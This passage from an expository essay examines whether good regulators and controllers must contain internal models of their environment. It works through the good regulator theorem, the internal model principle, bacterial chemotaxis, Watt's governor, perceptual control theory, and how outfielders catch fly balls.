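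He then allows X to leave some doubt about S, and replaces low entropy with high expected utility. Utility is a score for outcomes, and minus the squared deviation would be one example. For each observation x, the regulator uses the action r that maximises

Σ P(s | x) u(r, s)

where u(r, s) is the utility of using r in state s and the sum runs over the states. The observation affects this sum only through P(s | x), the probabilities of the states given the observation, which statisticians call the posterior distribution. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem both times and has no reason to act differently.

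Different posteriors need not lead to different actions. Over ten hours, the pellet stove's controller should clean the stove whether the probability of ash is 50 or 90 per cent, so someone who saw it do this couldn't tell which the probability was.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same result holds for entropy, which is harder to minimise because the observations interact. For example, if a regulator always gets 0 after one observation and 1 after another, and the two observations are equally common, the entropy is zero after each observation but 1 bit overall. Harwood proved that the result does hold. When a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation, its overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always using one or the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and higher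 if the parts differ, so the regulator can always do at least as well by settling on one action. Harwood stresses that this result and its predecessors describe only how a good regulator responds to its inputs. Its internal structure could be anything that produces those responses.

To say something about the inside, Wentworth adds a memory and a second signal. The regulator receives X and stores some of the information in a memory, M. Later it receives a signal Y, which determines which of several "games" it is playing, and it has to choose an action from M and Y alone. He sets out four conditions:

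1. The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as the best decisions allow.
4. For any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions, two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior:

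M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The proof has two halves. If the posteriors differ, the regulator must act differently for some Y, and since Y is the same in both cases, M must differ. If the posteriors are the same, the same actions are best for every Y, so storing the observations differently would waste memory.

The table shows how this works if X reveals the state and Y is the set point. The best actions, judged by squared deviation, are as follows:

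| Set point | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b or c | c |
| 1 | b | a | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

If the set point is always 0, the memory only has to record whether the system is in state 1, which takes 0.918 bits on average. Adding 1 as a possible set point changes nothing, because states 2 and 3 still have the same best action. But if the set point can also be 2, the regulator should use action a in state 2, where it can only get within 1 of the set point, and action b in state 3, where it can hit it exactly. The memory then has to distinguish all three states, which takes 1.585 bits. So a controller with a variable set point may need more information about its plant than one with a fixed set point, but only if the new set points require different actions in states that previously shared one.

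### How much the repair establishes

This improves on the 1970 theorem because it concerns something inside the regulator, and a regulator that always does the same thing can't satisfy it unless there is nothing to know. It also somewhat supports the idea that a good controller needs a model when its circumstances vary too much for a single rule. If the regulator knew from the start which game it would play, it could choose an action as soon as it saw X and remember only that action.

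The fourth condition is demanding when the regulator is uncertain about the state. Suppose X rules out state 1 and leaves a probability q that the system is in state 3. If the set point is 0 or 1, the regulator can use c or a to hit it exactly whatever q is. If the set point is 2, using a gives a squared deviation of 1, while using b gives an expected squared deviation of 4(1 − q), which is smaller only when q is above 3/4. The memory must therefore record whether q is above 3/4, but it can treat probabilities of 10 and 70 per cent as the same. The regulator would need the exact value of q only if there were a game that separates any two probabilities, such as an offer to bet on state 3 at any odds.

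More generally, a regulator with k actions and n possible games has at most kⁿ plans for how to act in each game, so it never needs more than kⁿ memory states. That is 27 for the three actions and three set points in the table, whereas there are infinitely many possible posteriors. The memory has to keep the information needed to choose actions for the possible goals, which may be very little if there are few goals.

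The third condition is an idealisation too. A regulator with plenty of storage could keep all of X and act optimally without condensing it into a posterior. The forum post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* recasts the repair in terms of minimal sufficient statistics, which are the smallest summaries of data that keep everything relevant to an unknown quantity. It also argues that for maximising utility, a model of the environment may be less important than a value function, which estimates the utility to expect from a given position.

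One reader of Wentworth's post took it to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. That conclusion would follow only if training found the best possible policy and pushed the network to store as little information as possible. Later theorems about agents with families of goals allow for imperfect performance, which makes them easier to apply to real systems.

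Even when all four conditions hold, the memory contains only beliefs about the system's state, not about how actions affect it. In Pearl's terms, P(S | x) is only an association. The information about the effects of actions is in the rule that turns M and Y into an action, and for the three set points this rule could be a list of nine entries that an engineer wrote in advance. The regulator also doesn't need to forecast how the system will change, because it acts only once, on the same state that X carries information about.

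## The internal model principle

Unlike the regulators in these theorems, a heating controller acts repeatedly against continuing disturbances, such as a cold spell or the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature. In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a theorem about this case for linear systems, whose response to two influences together is the sum of their responses to each. If a linear controller removes a persistent disturbance completely, and still does so after the plant's parameters shift slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Control theorists call this the internal model principle.

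### A constant disturbance

Suppose the furnace's output can vary continuously. In each minute the house loses d degrees and the furnace adds u(t), so the deviation e from the set point changes as follows:

e(t + 1) = e(t) + u(t) − d

Under proportional feedback, the furnace's output is a fixed multiple of the deviation, u(t) = −k e(t). The temperature stops changing when the furnace adds as much heat as the house loses, which means −k e = d, or

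e = −d/k

With a heat loss of 0.05 degrees a minute and a gain of k = 0.1, the room stays half a degree too cold. The deviation can't be zero, because the furnace would then supply no heat. Doubling k halves the deviation, but if k is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it corrects, and the temperature swings ever more widely. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, says engineers understood by the 1930s that error feedback alone can shrink the final error only with a high gain.

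A designer could add a constant 0.05 to the furnace's output, which removes the deviation until the weather changes. If the loss then rises to 0.08 degrees a minute, the room settles 0.3 degrees too cold.

Integral action solves the problem by keeping a running total, s, of past deviations:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + e(t)

u(t) = −k e(t) − m s(t)

When the system comes to rest, the total has stopped changing, which requires e to be zero. The furnace's heat then depends only on the total, so −m s = d. With m = 0.002, the total settles at −25 degree-minutes, at which the furnace supplies exactly 0.05 degrees a minute. If the loss rises to 0.08, the total moves to −40 and the room returns to its set point. If the furnace ages and delivers only nine tenths of its former heat, the total moves from −25 to about −28, and the room again returns to its set point. Nobody has to measure the heat loss or the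 furnace's decline. Quanta Magazine (2019) explains that feedback can respond to the size of an error, its accumulated amount or its rate of change, and that only feedback on the accumulated amount corrects the error completely.

The running total is the "internal model" here. A constant disturbance obeys d(t + 1) = d(t). As long as the deviation is zero, the total obeys the same rule, s(t + 1) = s(t), and past deviations have brought it to the value needed to offset the disturbance.

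### A disturbance that oscillates

Now divide the day into six steps of four hours. Suppose that the heat loss in each step, compared with the day's average, is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 degrees, and that this pattern repeats every day. These numbers are samples from a sine wave, and each is the previous number minus the one before that:

d(t + 1) = d(t) − d(t − 1)

Every sine wave with a period of six steps obeys this rule. The two starting values determine its size and timing.

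Integral action can't cancel this disturbance. To keep the deviation at zero, u(t) has to equal d(t) at every step, but while the deviation is zero the running total doesn't change, and neither does the furnace's output. The controller needs a part that goes on oscillating, with a period of 24 hours, when its input is zero. The following controller has one, called v:

u(t) = v(t) − 2e(t)

v(t + 1) = v(t) − v(t − 1) + e(t − 1)

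If the room begins at its set point and the oscillator begins at rest, the first eight steps are as follows (a negative output means less heat than the day's average):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heat loss, d | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation, e | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillator, v | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
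| Furnace output, u | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The single deviation at step 2 starts the oscillator with the right size and timing. From step 4 onwards, the oscillator matches each change in heat loss as it happens, without any further error as input. It can do this only for a cycle of six steps. A five-step cycle or a constant disturbance would leave a deviation that never died away. To cancel a constant disturbance as well as the daily cycle, the controller would need both an integrator and an oscillator.

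### The proof and its assumptions

Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* gives a short proof for linear systems. In such a system, the Laplace transform of the output equals the transform of the input multiplied by a ratio of two polynomials, p(s)/q(s). If D is the transform of the disturbance (the input) and E is the transform of the deviation (the output), then E = (p/q)D. The transform of a sine wave of frequency ω has the factor s² + ω² in its denominator, which represents an oscillation that never dies away. The deviation can therefore die away only if p contains the same factor and cancels it.

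Dividing q by p gives q = ap + b, where b is the remainder, and the equation for E becomes

E = (1/a) × [D − (b/p)E]

This is a feedback loop in which b/p acts on the deviation. The denominator p contains the factor s² + ω², so b/p is an oscillator of frequency ω. For a constant disturbance, the factor is s, and 1/s represents an integrator.

Francis and Wonham assume that the plant and the controller are separate, that both are linear, and that an outside linear system generates the disturbance. The result also covers a moving set point if an outside linear system generates it. Francis and Wonham also require the regulation to keep working despite small changes in the plant. Some such condition is necessary because, as Sontag points out, a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly but contains no generator. A perfectly insulated house would be an example. A feedforward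 controller with an outdoor thermometer could also cancel the daily cycle without an oscillator, but only if its figure for the heat loss were exactly right.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, says that the internal model principle generally has no complete version for nonlinear systems with the same guarantees. Sontag proves a version for one class of nonlinear systems. It doesn't require the regulation to survive changes in the plant, but it does require the output to register sudden changes in the input and the generator of the disturbance to keep returning close to its earlier states, as a daily cycle does. It also adds two technical conditions.

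Wonham gives a more abstract version that uses only sets and functions, so it doesn't depend on linearity. This generality comes from strong assumptions, one of which is that while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, object that noise can break this assumption. For example, a controller that must hold a draughty room within half a degree of its set point has to keep reacting to the draughts. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that under perfect regulation the environment's state determines the states of the plant and the controller. A reader of a forum explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The explainer's author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting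 claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions.

Thobani argues that the abstract version's definition of a model is also too broad. He imagines a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The length of its suspension spring corresponds to the height of the ground, and the bicycle meets all of Wonham's assumptions. But the spring can't be used to predict the next bump, because its length follows the ground only while the ground presses on it. Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that a controller can use. The oscillator in the heating example seems to pass this test, since it runs on its own while the deviation is zero and its output determines how much the furnace heats the room. His objection therefore weakens the abstract definition more than the linear theorem.

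### What the controller copies

The oscillator has the same dynamics as the daily cycle, but it doesn't represent the house or the furnace. The controller in the table eventually removes the deviation with any furnace up to 1.2 times as strong as the one in the example, although a very weak furnace takes much longer. Someone who took the controller apart couldn't work out how much a given command warms the room.

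The rest of the controller carries some information about the plant, because its gains need the right sign and a suitable size to keep the loop stable. But the same gains work for a wide range of plants, and the theorem doesn't require the controller to contain a copy of any of them.

The oscillator also does not represent the causes of the disturbance. It would cancel a daily cycle whether it came from the sun or from a bakery next door. If the bakery closed, the controller would keep adjusting the furnace on the old schedule until the resulting deviations stopped the oscillator. In Pearl's terms, the oscillator's rule is only an association between earlier and later values of the disturbance.

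The theorem also leaves out the cases that matter most to Bach. Baltieri and colleagues show that an observer can interpret such a controller as a simple Bayesian reasoner. They also stress that the principle assumes an autonomous environment, one that the controller's actions don't affect. That assumption may be reasonable for the weather, but a generator that runs by itself can't reproduce the behaviour of residents who react to the heating.

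The principle is a better argument for internal models than the good regulator theorem, because it shows that the controller must contain a certain structure and explains what that structure does. The structure is a model in the first sense distinguished earlier, since its states change as those of the disturbance's generator do, and it even forecasts the disturbance. But it isn't a forward model of the plant, because it doesn't take actions as inputs, and it isn't a causal model of the environment.

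### Exact adaptation in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards substances that attract it, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by changing how often it tumbles in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant suddenly rises, the activity of the enzymes that control its motors changes, then returns to its earlier level even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this return "adaptation". Integral action would produce the same pattern, in which a deviation vanishes under a constant disturbance.

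Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the amounts of the proteins in the cell's chemotaxis network, which is like changing the parameters of a plant. The cell's adaptation time and steady-state behaviour varied a lot, but the precision of its adaptation did not. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler's model of the network has integral control built into its structure. Yi and colleagues also argued that any network needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly and robustly.

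Sontag finds the integrator in a simple model of the cell's receptors. Let B be the total concentration of receptors, whether or not they have attractant bound to them, and let y be the difference between the resting level of receptor activity and its present level. When attractant binds to a receptor, the receptor moves from the unbound group to the bound group, which leaves B unchanged. The terms for binding therefore cancel when one adds the equations for the two groups, and what remains is

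dB/dt = y

B is a running total of the deviations, like s in the heating example. It can stop changing only when y is zero, whatever the concentration of the attractant.

The experiment supports robust adaptation, but robust adaptation implies an integrator only if it is exact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a living cell. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to most cells. Proportional feedback can get close to the set point without an integrator. In the heating example, with a constant loss of 0.05 degrees a minute, setting k to 1 leaves a shortfall of only 0.05 degrees.

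Even if *E. coli* adapts exactly, its internal model amounts to the rule that a constant concentration stays constant. This model doesn't represent where the food is or how tumbling will change the cell's position.

### The governor and its set point

James Watt's centrifugal governor, a standard example of feedback, regulates the speed of a steam engine. A spindle turns with the engine and carries two balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve; if it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that, contrary to the usual description, the governor does not keep the engine at a constant speed. The angle of the arms both measures the speed and sets the valve, so the governor can admit more steam only if the engine runs more slowly. An engine that powers several looms will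 therefore settle at a slightly lower speed if it has to power another.

The governor is a proportional controller, and Weinberger gives a simplified equation for the steam it supplies:

steam = k(ω_r − ω) + b

Here ω is the engine's speed, ω_r is the "desired" speed, and b is a constant called the bias. At a steady speed, the steam matches the load. If k is 5, the desired speed is 100 revolutions a minute and the bias is 50, the engine runs at 100 revolutions a minute under a load of 50 units and at 98 under a load of 60.

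Weinberger concludes that nothing inside the governor corresponds to its desired speed. The equation supports this, because only the sum kω_r + b, which is 550 in the example, affects what the governor does. A desired speed of 90 with a bias of 100 gives the same sum, so it describes the same device. With integral action, the engine returns to ω_r whatever the load, and changing ω_r from 100 to 90 lowers the final speed by exactly 10. Weinberger thinks an integral controller has a set point in a way that the governor doesn't, because the controller has to keep track of past departures from that value. He adds that engineers didn't achieve this kind of control until the 1920s.

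In his view, the governor's more important function is to match the supply of steam to the load. He makes a similar point about the body, where temperature and blood pressure vary between waking and sleeping and with physical activity. He doesn't deny that keeping such quantities within a range is useful, but he thinks the emphasis on constancy hides how the body adjusts to changing demands.

Weinberger shows the matching with causal models that distinguish short-run from long-run effects. His simplest example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain makes water leave faster at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow. In the long run, the tap determines the outflow and the drain affects only the depth. Similarly, the load on a governed engine determines its long-run supply of steam, because the speed changes until the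 two match.

So controlling a variable is different from intervening on it in Pearl's sense. The intervention do(speed = 100) would cut the speed off from its usual causes, including the load and the steam. If someone did this with a powerful motor that held the shaft at exactly 100 revolutions a minute, the governor's arms would stay at one angle, and the valve would admit the same amount of steam however many looms were running. The governor can respond to a new loom only because the loom can slow the engine down.

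## The case for control without a model

The governor keeps a steam engine running at nearly the same speed as looms start and stop, although it cannot detect them. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, argues in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that most human and animal behaviour works in much the same way. His theory holds that organisms act to keep what they sense close to internal set points. If simple feedback loops can explain skilled behaviour, good control is weaker evidence for an internal model than Bach's argument suggests.

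### Controlling what is sensed

Powers's main claim is that a control system controls its input, not its output. On a windy road, for example, a driver keeps the view of the lane nearly constant, while the angle of the steering wheel changes with every gust. Engineers' diagrams show the set point as an input to the controller because a user sets it with a dial. Powers thinks this led psychologists to confuse set points with stimuli. In an animal, he says, the set point is determined by internal processes, which in his wider theory are other control loops.

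Some arithmetic shows how such a loop deals with disturbances it can't identify. Suppose an open window would cool a room by 5 degrees if the heating didn't change. For each degree the room is below its set point, the controller adds enough heat to warm it by G degrees in the long run. G is called the loop gain. If the room settles e degrees below the set point, then

e = 5 − Ge, so e = 5/(1 + G)

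With a loop gain G of 9, the room ends up half a degree too cold, and the extra heating makes up the other 4.5 degrees. The loop divides the effect of any steady disturbance by 1 + G, whether it comes from a window, a cold spell or a leaking roof. The only exception is a fault in the sensor. The cruise control described earlier has a loop gain of 100, so it cut the effect of a hill by a factor of 101.

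The loop gain needn't be precise either. If the heater loses a third of its power, G falls from 9 to 6 and the room settles 0.7 degrees too cold. A feedforward controller that measured the draught and set the heat as if the heater still had full power would leave the room 1.7 degrees too cold.

Powers tested practised subjects on a task in which they watched a bar of light on a screen and moved a stick to keep the bar level with a row of dots. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the stick's effect. The bar typically stayed within about 2 per cent of full scale of its target. The stick's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99, although subjects could sense the disturbance only through the small movements of the bar. Powers had first used regular waves as the disturbance, but after a critic suggested that subjects were memorising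 them, he switched to a random sequence that repeats only after 37,000 hours.

He estimated the subjects' loop gain at 30 or more, which leaves about 3 per cent of a disturbance uncorrected. He then changed the link between the stick and the bar so that a movement had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most subjects did not notice the change and tracked as well as before, but the graph of stick position against disturbance now followed the inverse of the new link. Feedback had produced this match, and the graph described the apparatus, although an experimenter might have thought that the subjects had learned an equation.

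The same reasoning gives predictions about animals that press a lever for food. If an animal maintains an intake of two pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times when each takes 20. Giving it one free pellet a minute should then cut the 40 presses to 20, and giving it two should stop the pressing. Powers says observations match this pattern, except on extreme schedules.

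These results are strong evidence that a controller needn't predict or even sense a disturbance to cancel it. The subjects may still have had a model of the stick, since they had practiced enough to learn what it did. The disturbance was also slow, with cycles of about five seconds or longer.

### Is there a model in a thermostat?

Richard Kennaway makes a more direct argument against internal models in *Without models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He uses "model" to mean something whose parts relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the world do, especially if it can be used to predict. A thermostat compares the current temperature reading with two thresholds and operates a switch. Nothing in it corresponds to a window, the weather or the temperature an hour from now. The designer had a model of the house, but Kennaway says it stayed in the designer's head.

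One commenter replied that a controller has a model whenever it shares mutual information with its environment, meaning that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Kennaway accepts that the bend of a bimetallic strip is a trivial model of the temperature. But a thermometer contains the same model and doesn't control anything. A thermostat controls the temperature because of its rule, "on below this temperature, off above that one", which he says doesn't represent anything. This seems a good answer, because if mutual information were enough, a puddle would be a model of the weather.

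Another commenter raises a stronger objection, that the rule works because a designer reasoned about heaters and rooms or, in an animal, because evolution eliminated rules that failed. A thermostat might benefit from its designer's reasoning, just as a person who repeats a well-considered decision without rethinking it still benefits from the original reasoning. Kennaway replies that this explains how the thermostat came to exist, but that its operation depends only on what the designer put into it.

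But the designer did build in the causal fact that heating warms the room. A designer who relied on the correlation in the earlier winter's log would have wired the switch backwards. A good loop therefore depends on the effect of an intervention, and an engineer who found a working thermostat could infer from it that heating warms the room.

The designer's knowledge that the heater warms the room gives the thermostat a very small model in Richens and colleagues' sense, in which a policy contains information about the environment. It doesn't give the thermostat a forward model. The thermostat can't use this fact to compare two heating schedules, and it can't detect when the fact stops being true. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would respond to a cold room by making it colder. The designer's knowledge is a good reply to the claim that control needs no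 causal information, but the thermostat still doesn't represent the consequences of different actions, as Bach's controller must.

A further comment concerns problems for which a linear controller is optimal. A controller that carried out full Bayesian inference would give the same outputs and have no use for extra information about past readings. The commenter took this as evidence that the linear controller has an implicit model. It also means that we can't tell from good performance on these problems whether a controller performs the inference. Since one linear controller can be optimal for several problems, an observer has to assume what its goals are before working out what it implicitly assumes about the plant.

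### Vehicles, robots and evolved agents

Simple control loops can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the cart turns towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the cart turns away. An observer might call the first cart aggressive and the second timid, although they differ only in wiring.

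In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT from layers of simple links between sensors and motors. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot explore. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to keep a detailed internal copy. Randall Beer evolved small neural networks to control simulated agents, then analysed how each network interacted with the agent's body and surroundings. One of his agents could tell falling circles from falling diamonds by moving side to side beneath them.

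*Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) uses a task that seems to call for prediction, which helps address the objection that earlier researchers chose tasks suited to reactive control. A simulated robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a ten-neuron network of the kind Beer used had to approach a lamp. Half of each sensor's input came from the motor on the same side. The network could in principle have predicted this interference from its own motor commands and subtracted it, which is how many psychologists explain why people can't tickle themselves.

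In one version, a motor caused interference only above about half power. The best evolved robot avoided interference on its left side by running that motor at roughly 32 to 42 per cent of full power, while its ancestor, which had evolved without interference, typically used 82 per cent. In another version, interference increased with the square of the motor's power, so the robot couldn't avoid it. Its right motor surged when the lamp came into the right sensor's view, and the resulting interference strengthened the signal. When Garner and Egbert removed the interference, the robot successfully approached the lamp in only 2 of 12 positions.

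This shows that a controller can cope with the sensory effects of its own actions by changing those actions, without predicting the effects. It doesn't show that prediction would work worse. Garner and Egbert expected a predictor to score higher in the half-power version, because the robot could then have kept its speed. They started evolution from robots that already approached the lamp, and small changes to that behaviour may have been easier to find than a new predictor.

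Light-seeking vehicles can also have an explicit model. The one in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) has just four variables, one for each light sensor and each wheel-speed sensor, and none for the lamp's position.

### Catching a fly ball

Prediction seems more necessary for a baseball outfielder, who has to reach the place where a ball will land several seconds later. According to *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, the standard explanation is that the fielder sees the ball's initial speed and direction, simulates its flight internally and runs to the predicted landing point.

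In 1968, Seville Chapman proposed a rule that needs no landing point. The fielder watches the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation, which is its height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose the ball has horizontal speed v and a flight time T, there is no air resistance, and gravity is g. At time t its height is gt(T − t)/2. For a fielder standing at the landing point, its distance is v(T − t), so

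tan(elevation) = gt/(2v)

This increases at a constant rate. For example, take a ball that leaves the bat at 15 metres a second forwards and 20 upwards, with g rounded to 10. It lands 60 metres away after 4 seconds, and three stationary fielders would see these tangents:

| Time | At the landing point | 15 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
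| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 3 seconds | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains that a ball will land in front of a fielder if its rise in the fielder's view slows down, and will fly overhead if the rise speeds up. The fielder can therefore run forwards or backwards to keep the ball rising at a constant rate in their view. This is a feedback loop with a set point of zero optical acceleration.

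In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) doubted that people can judge acceleration well enough to use this rule. They proposed instead that fielders run so that the ball's image rises in a straight line against the background. They filmed two students catching balls launched from about 50 metres away, and analysed 28 catches after excluding three balls launched straight at the fielder. In 71 per cent of the catches the running path curved significantly, and in 75 per cent the speed varied, as the straight-image rule predicts. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed that McBeath and colleagues expected from Chapman's rule.

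Both rules correct an error as the fielder runs, but on ordinary throws a fielder who predicts the landing point can take a similar path. Fink, Foo and Warren therefore used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The participants, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players, wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). Even when the ball followed a physically impossible path, they moved so as to cancel its optical acceleration. The results contradicted both the straight-image rule and the theory that fielders compute the landing point from a mental model of the ball's trajectory.

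*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) reopens the question with an experiment that varied gravity by 10 per cent in virtual reality and analysed data from 11 people. The changes in gravity altered the paths people took, and a controller based on optical acceleration didn't reproduce the pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that predicts the remaining flight time and the landing point fitted better, explaining 98 per cent of the variation in average sideways speed, compared with 94 per cent for the optical controller. The best fit gave Earth's normal gravity a weight of about a fifth and the simulated gravity the rest.

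Aguado and López-Moliner say that under normal gravity their model's predictions are nearly the same as the optical rule's, so the Brown experiment doesn't rule out their model. That experiment is better evidence against a single prediction made at the start than against one that the fielder keeps updating. The new experiment is also limited, because the balls landed only 3 metres from the starting position and disappeared for the last tenth of their flight, and participants got no feedback about success.

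The new model is also a feedback controller. It keeps revising its forecast using the ball's apparent size and motion, together with assumed values for gravity and the ball's real size, and adjusts running speed accordingly. Feedback control can therefore include prediction, with the forecast as the controlled quantity. But the forecast is about the ball, whose flight the fielder can't affect until the catch, so even if people do make it, it isn't a model of what their actions cause.

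A rule for running to the ball doesn't cover everything a fielder has to do. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) concludes that people don't use the cancelling of optical acceleration to judge whether they can catch a ball. The rule also doesn't account for obstacles. In the Los Angeles Times article *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995), Kaiser and McBeath say fielders run into walls because they are concentrating on the ball.

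### Letting the body do the work

A body can also reduce what its controller has to do. For example, a soft robotic hand bends around a fragile object, so its controller can be simpler than one for a rigid hand. Researchers call this morphological computation. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, measure it as

I(S′; S | A)

Here S is the present sensor reading, S′ is the next one and A is the action. The formula measures how much information the present reading adds about the next one when the action is already known. If a sensor is equally likely to be on or off and always keeps its reading, the value is 1 bit. If the next reading depends only on the action or on chance, the value is 0.

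Langer and Ay tested simulated agents on a racetrack. Each agent had two wall sensors and a controller with two internal units. An agent that touched a wall got stuck until it turned away. They measured the controller's complexity partly by "integrated information", how much each unit depends on the other's earlier state beyond what its own earlier state and the sensors explain.

Some agents could use an accurate record of how sensor readings followed from earlier readings and actions. In the successful ones, the internal units had almost no influence on movement, and the agents mainly reacted to their sensors. Cutting the connections between the units reduced the average share of time that agents weren't stuck only from 33.8 to 33.7 per cent. Agents with more accurate records also had more morphological computation.

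Other agents had to learn an internal model to predict their next readings. On average, they avoided getting stuck 15.2 per cent of the time. Similar agents without the connections did so 8.0 per cent of the time, which was barely better than moving at random. In the successful agents, integrated information rose for about 400 steps and then fell sharply.

This gives some support to the idea that an agent needs a more complex controller to learn a skill than to carry it out, as Bach suggests is true of driving. But Langer and Ay's learning method makes every agent use a world model to improve its behaviour, so the experiment can't show that learning requires one. A fairer test would include model-free learners on the same track.

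### When reactive control works

A reactive loop has to sense the results of its actions quickly enough. Suppose the controller with a loop gain of 9 makes its whole correction for the open window at once and takes another reading only when the heat has had its full effect. It adds 45 degrees' worth of heat to correct a 5-degree deviation, which makes the room 40 degrees too hot. The next correction leaves it 365 degrees too cold, at least on paper. Powers avoids this problem by letting the output move only a fraction K of the way towards its new value at each step. The remaining error is then multiplied at each step by

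1 − K(1 + G)

With K at 0.1 and G at 9, the room settles in one step. The same K keeps the loop stable for any loop gain below 19, so the designer needs to know the heater's strength only to within about a factor of two. Long delays between an action and its effect can also make a high-gain loop unstable.

The direction of the action's effect must also stay the same. In an extreme version of Powers's tracking task, the stick's effect reversed near the middle of the screen. Some subjects complained that the stick was broken, but they moved quickly across the reversed region to a position where feedback worked again, and performed as well as anyone else. A simulated controller with fixed settings did the same. If the effect had reversed everywhere, that controller would have kept increasing its error. To recover, it would have needed a way to discover that the stick now worked backwards, such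 as trying a small movement and observing the result.

Finally, the present deviation has to indicate a useful action. For the clogged pellet stove, a full ash pan does this, but the room's temperature doesn't. Chapman's rule works because optical acceleration indicates which way to run long before the ball lands. Reactive control can therefore avoid prediction if someone finds the right variable to sense, but finding it may take a lot of knowledge or practice. Chapman worked out his variable from the physics of a ball's flight, while Warren says players have to learn the skill.

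## The view that the observer supplies the model

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model, but they change the definition of having one. On their definition, a controller has a model if an observer can consistently describe its internal states as beliefs about its environment. The theorem covers even Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's simulated agents, which look like counterexamples.

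### Two coupled machines

The theorem treats the controller and its environment as two deterministic machines that move in discrete steps. At each step, the controller's internal state x determines its action, r(x). The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state and producing a sensor value s. The controller then moves to a new internal state that depends on x and s.

A thermostat with two switching points is a small example. It has two internal states, on and off, and the room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The room warms by 1 °C per step when the furnace is on and cools by 1 °C per step when it is off. The sensor then reads "low" at 17 °C or below, "middle" at 18 °C and "high" at 19 °C or above. A low reading turns the thermostat on, a high reading turns it off, and a middle reading leaves it unchanged.

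The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the combinations of internal state and environment state that count as acceptable. Suppose the room should stay between 17 and 19 °C, whatever the thermostat is doing. The good set then has six pairs:

| Now | One step later |
|---|---|
| on, 17 °C | on, 18 °C |
| on, 18 °C | off, 19 °C |
| off, 19 °C | off, 18 °C |
| off, 18 °C | on, 17 °C |
| on, 19 °C | off, 20 °C (outside G) |
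| off, 17 °C | on, 16 °C (outside G) |

The first four pairs form a cycle, so a system that starts in one of them stays in the good set forever. Virgo and colleagues call such a set of pairs a regulating set, R. It must contain at least one pair, lie inside the good set, and be impossible to leave. A controller is a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

The good set can also restrict the controller's own states, such as an animal's body temperature. The theorem still gives beliefs about the environment, so an organism that only keeps its own body within limits counts as having a model of its surroundings.

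### Reading the regulating set as beliefs

To find what the controller "believes" in state x, the observer collects every environment state that appears with x in the regulating set:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The thermostat's "on" state means that the room is at 17 or 18 °C, and its "off" state means that the room is at 18 or 19 °C. Each of these beliefs is a list of possible temperatures, without probabilities.

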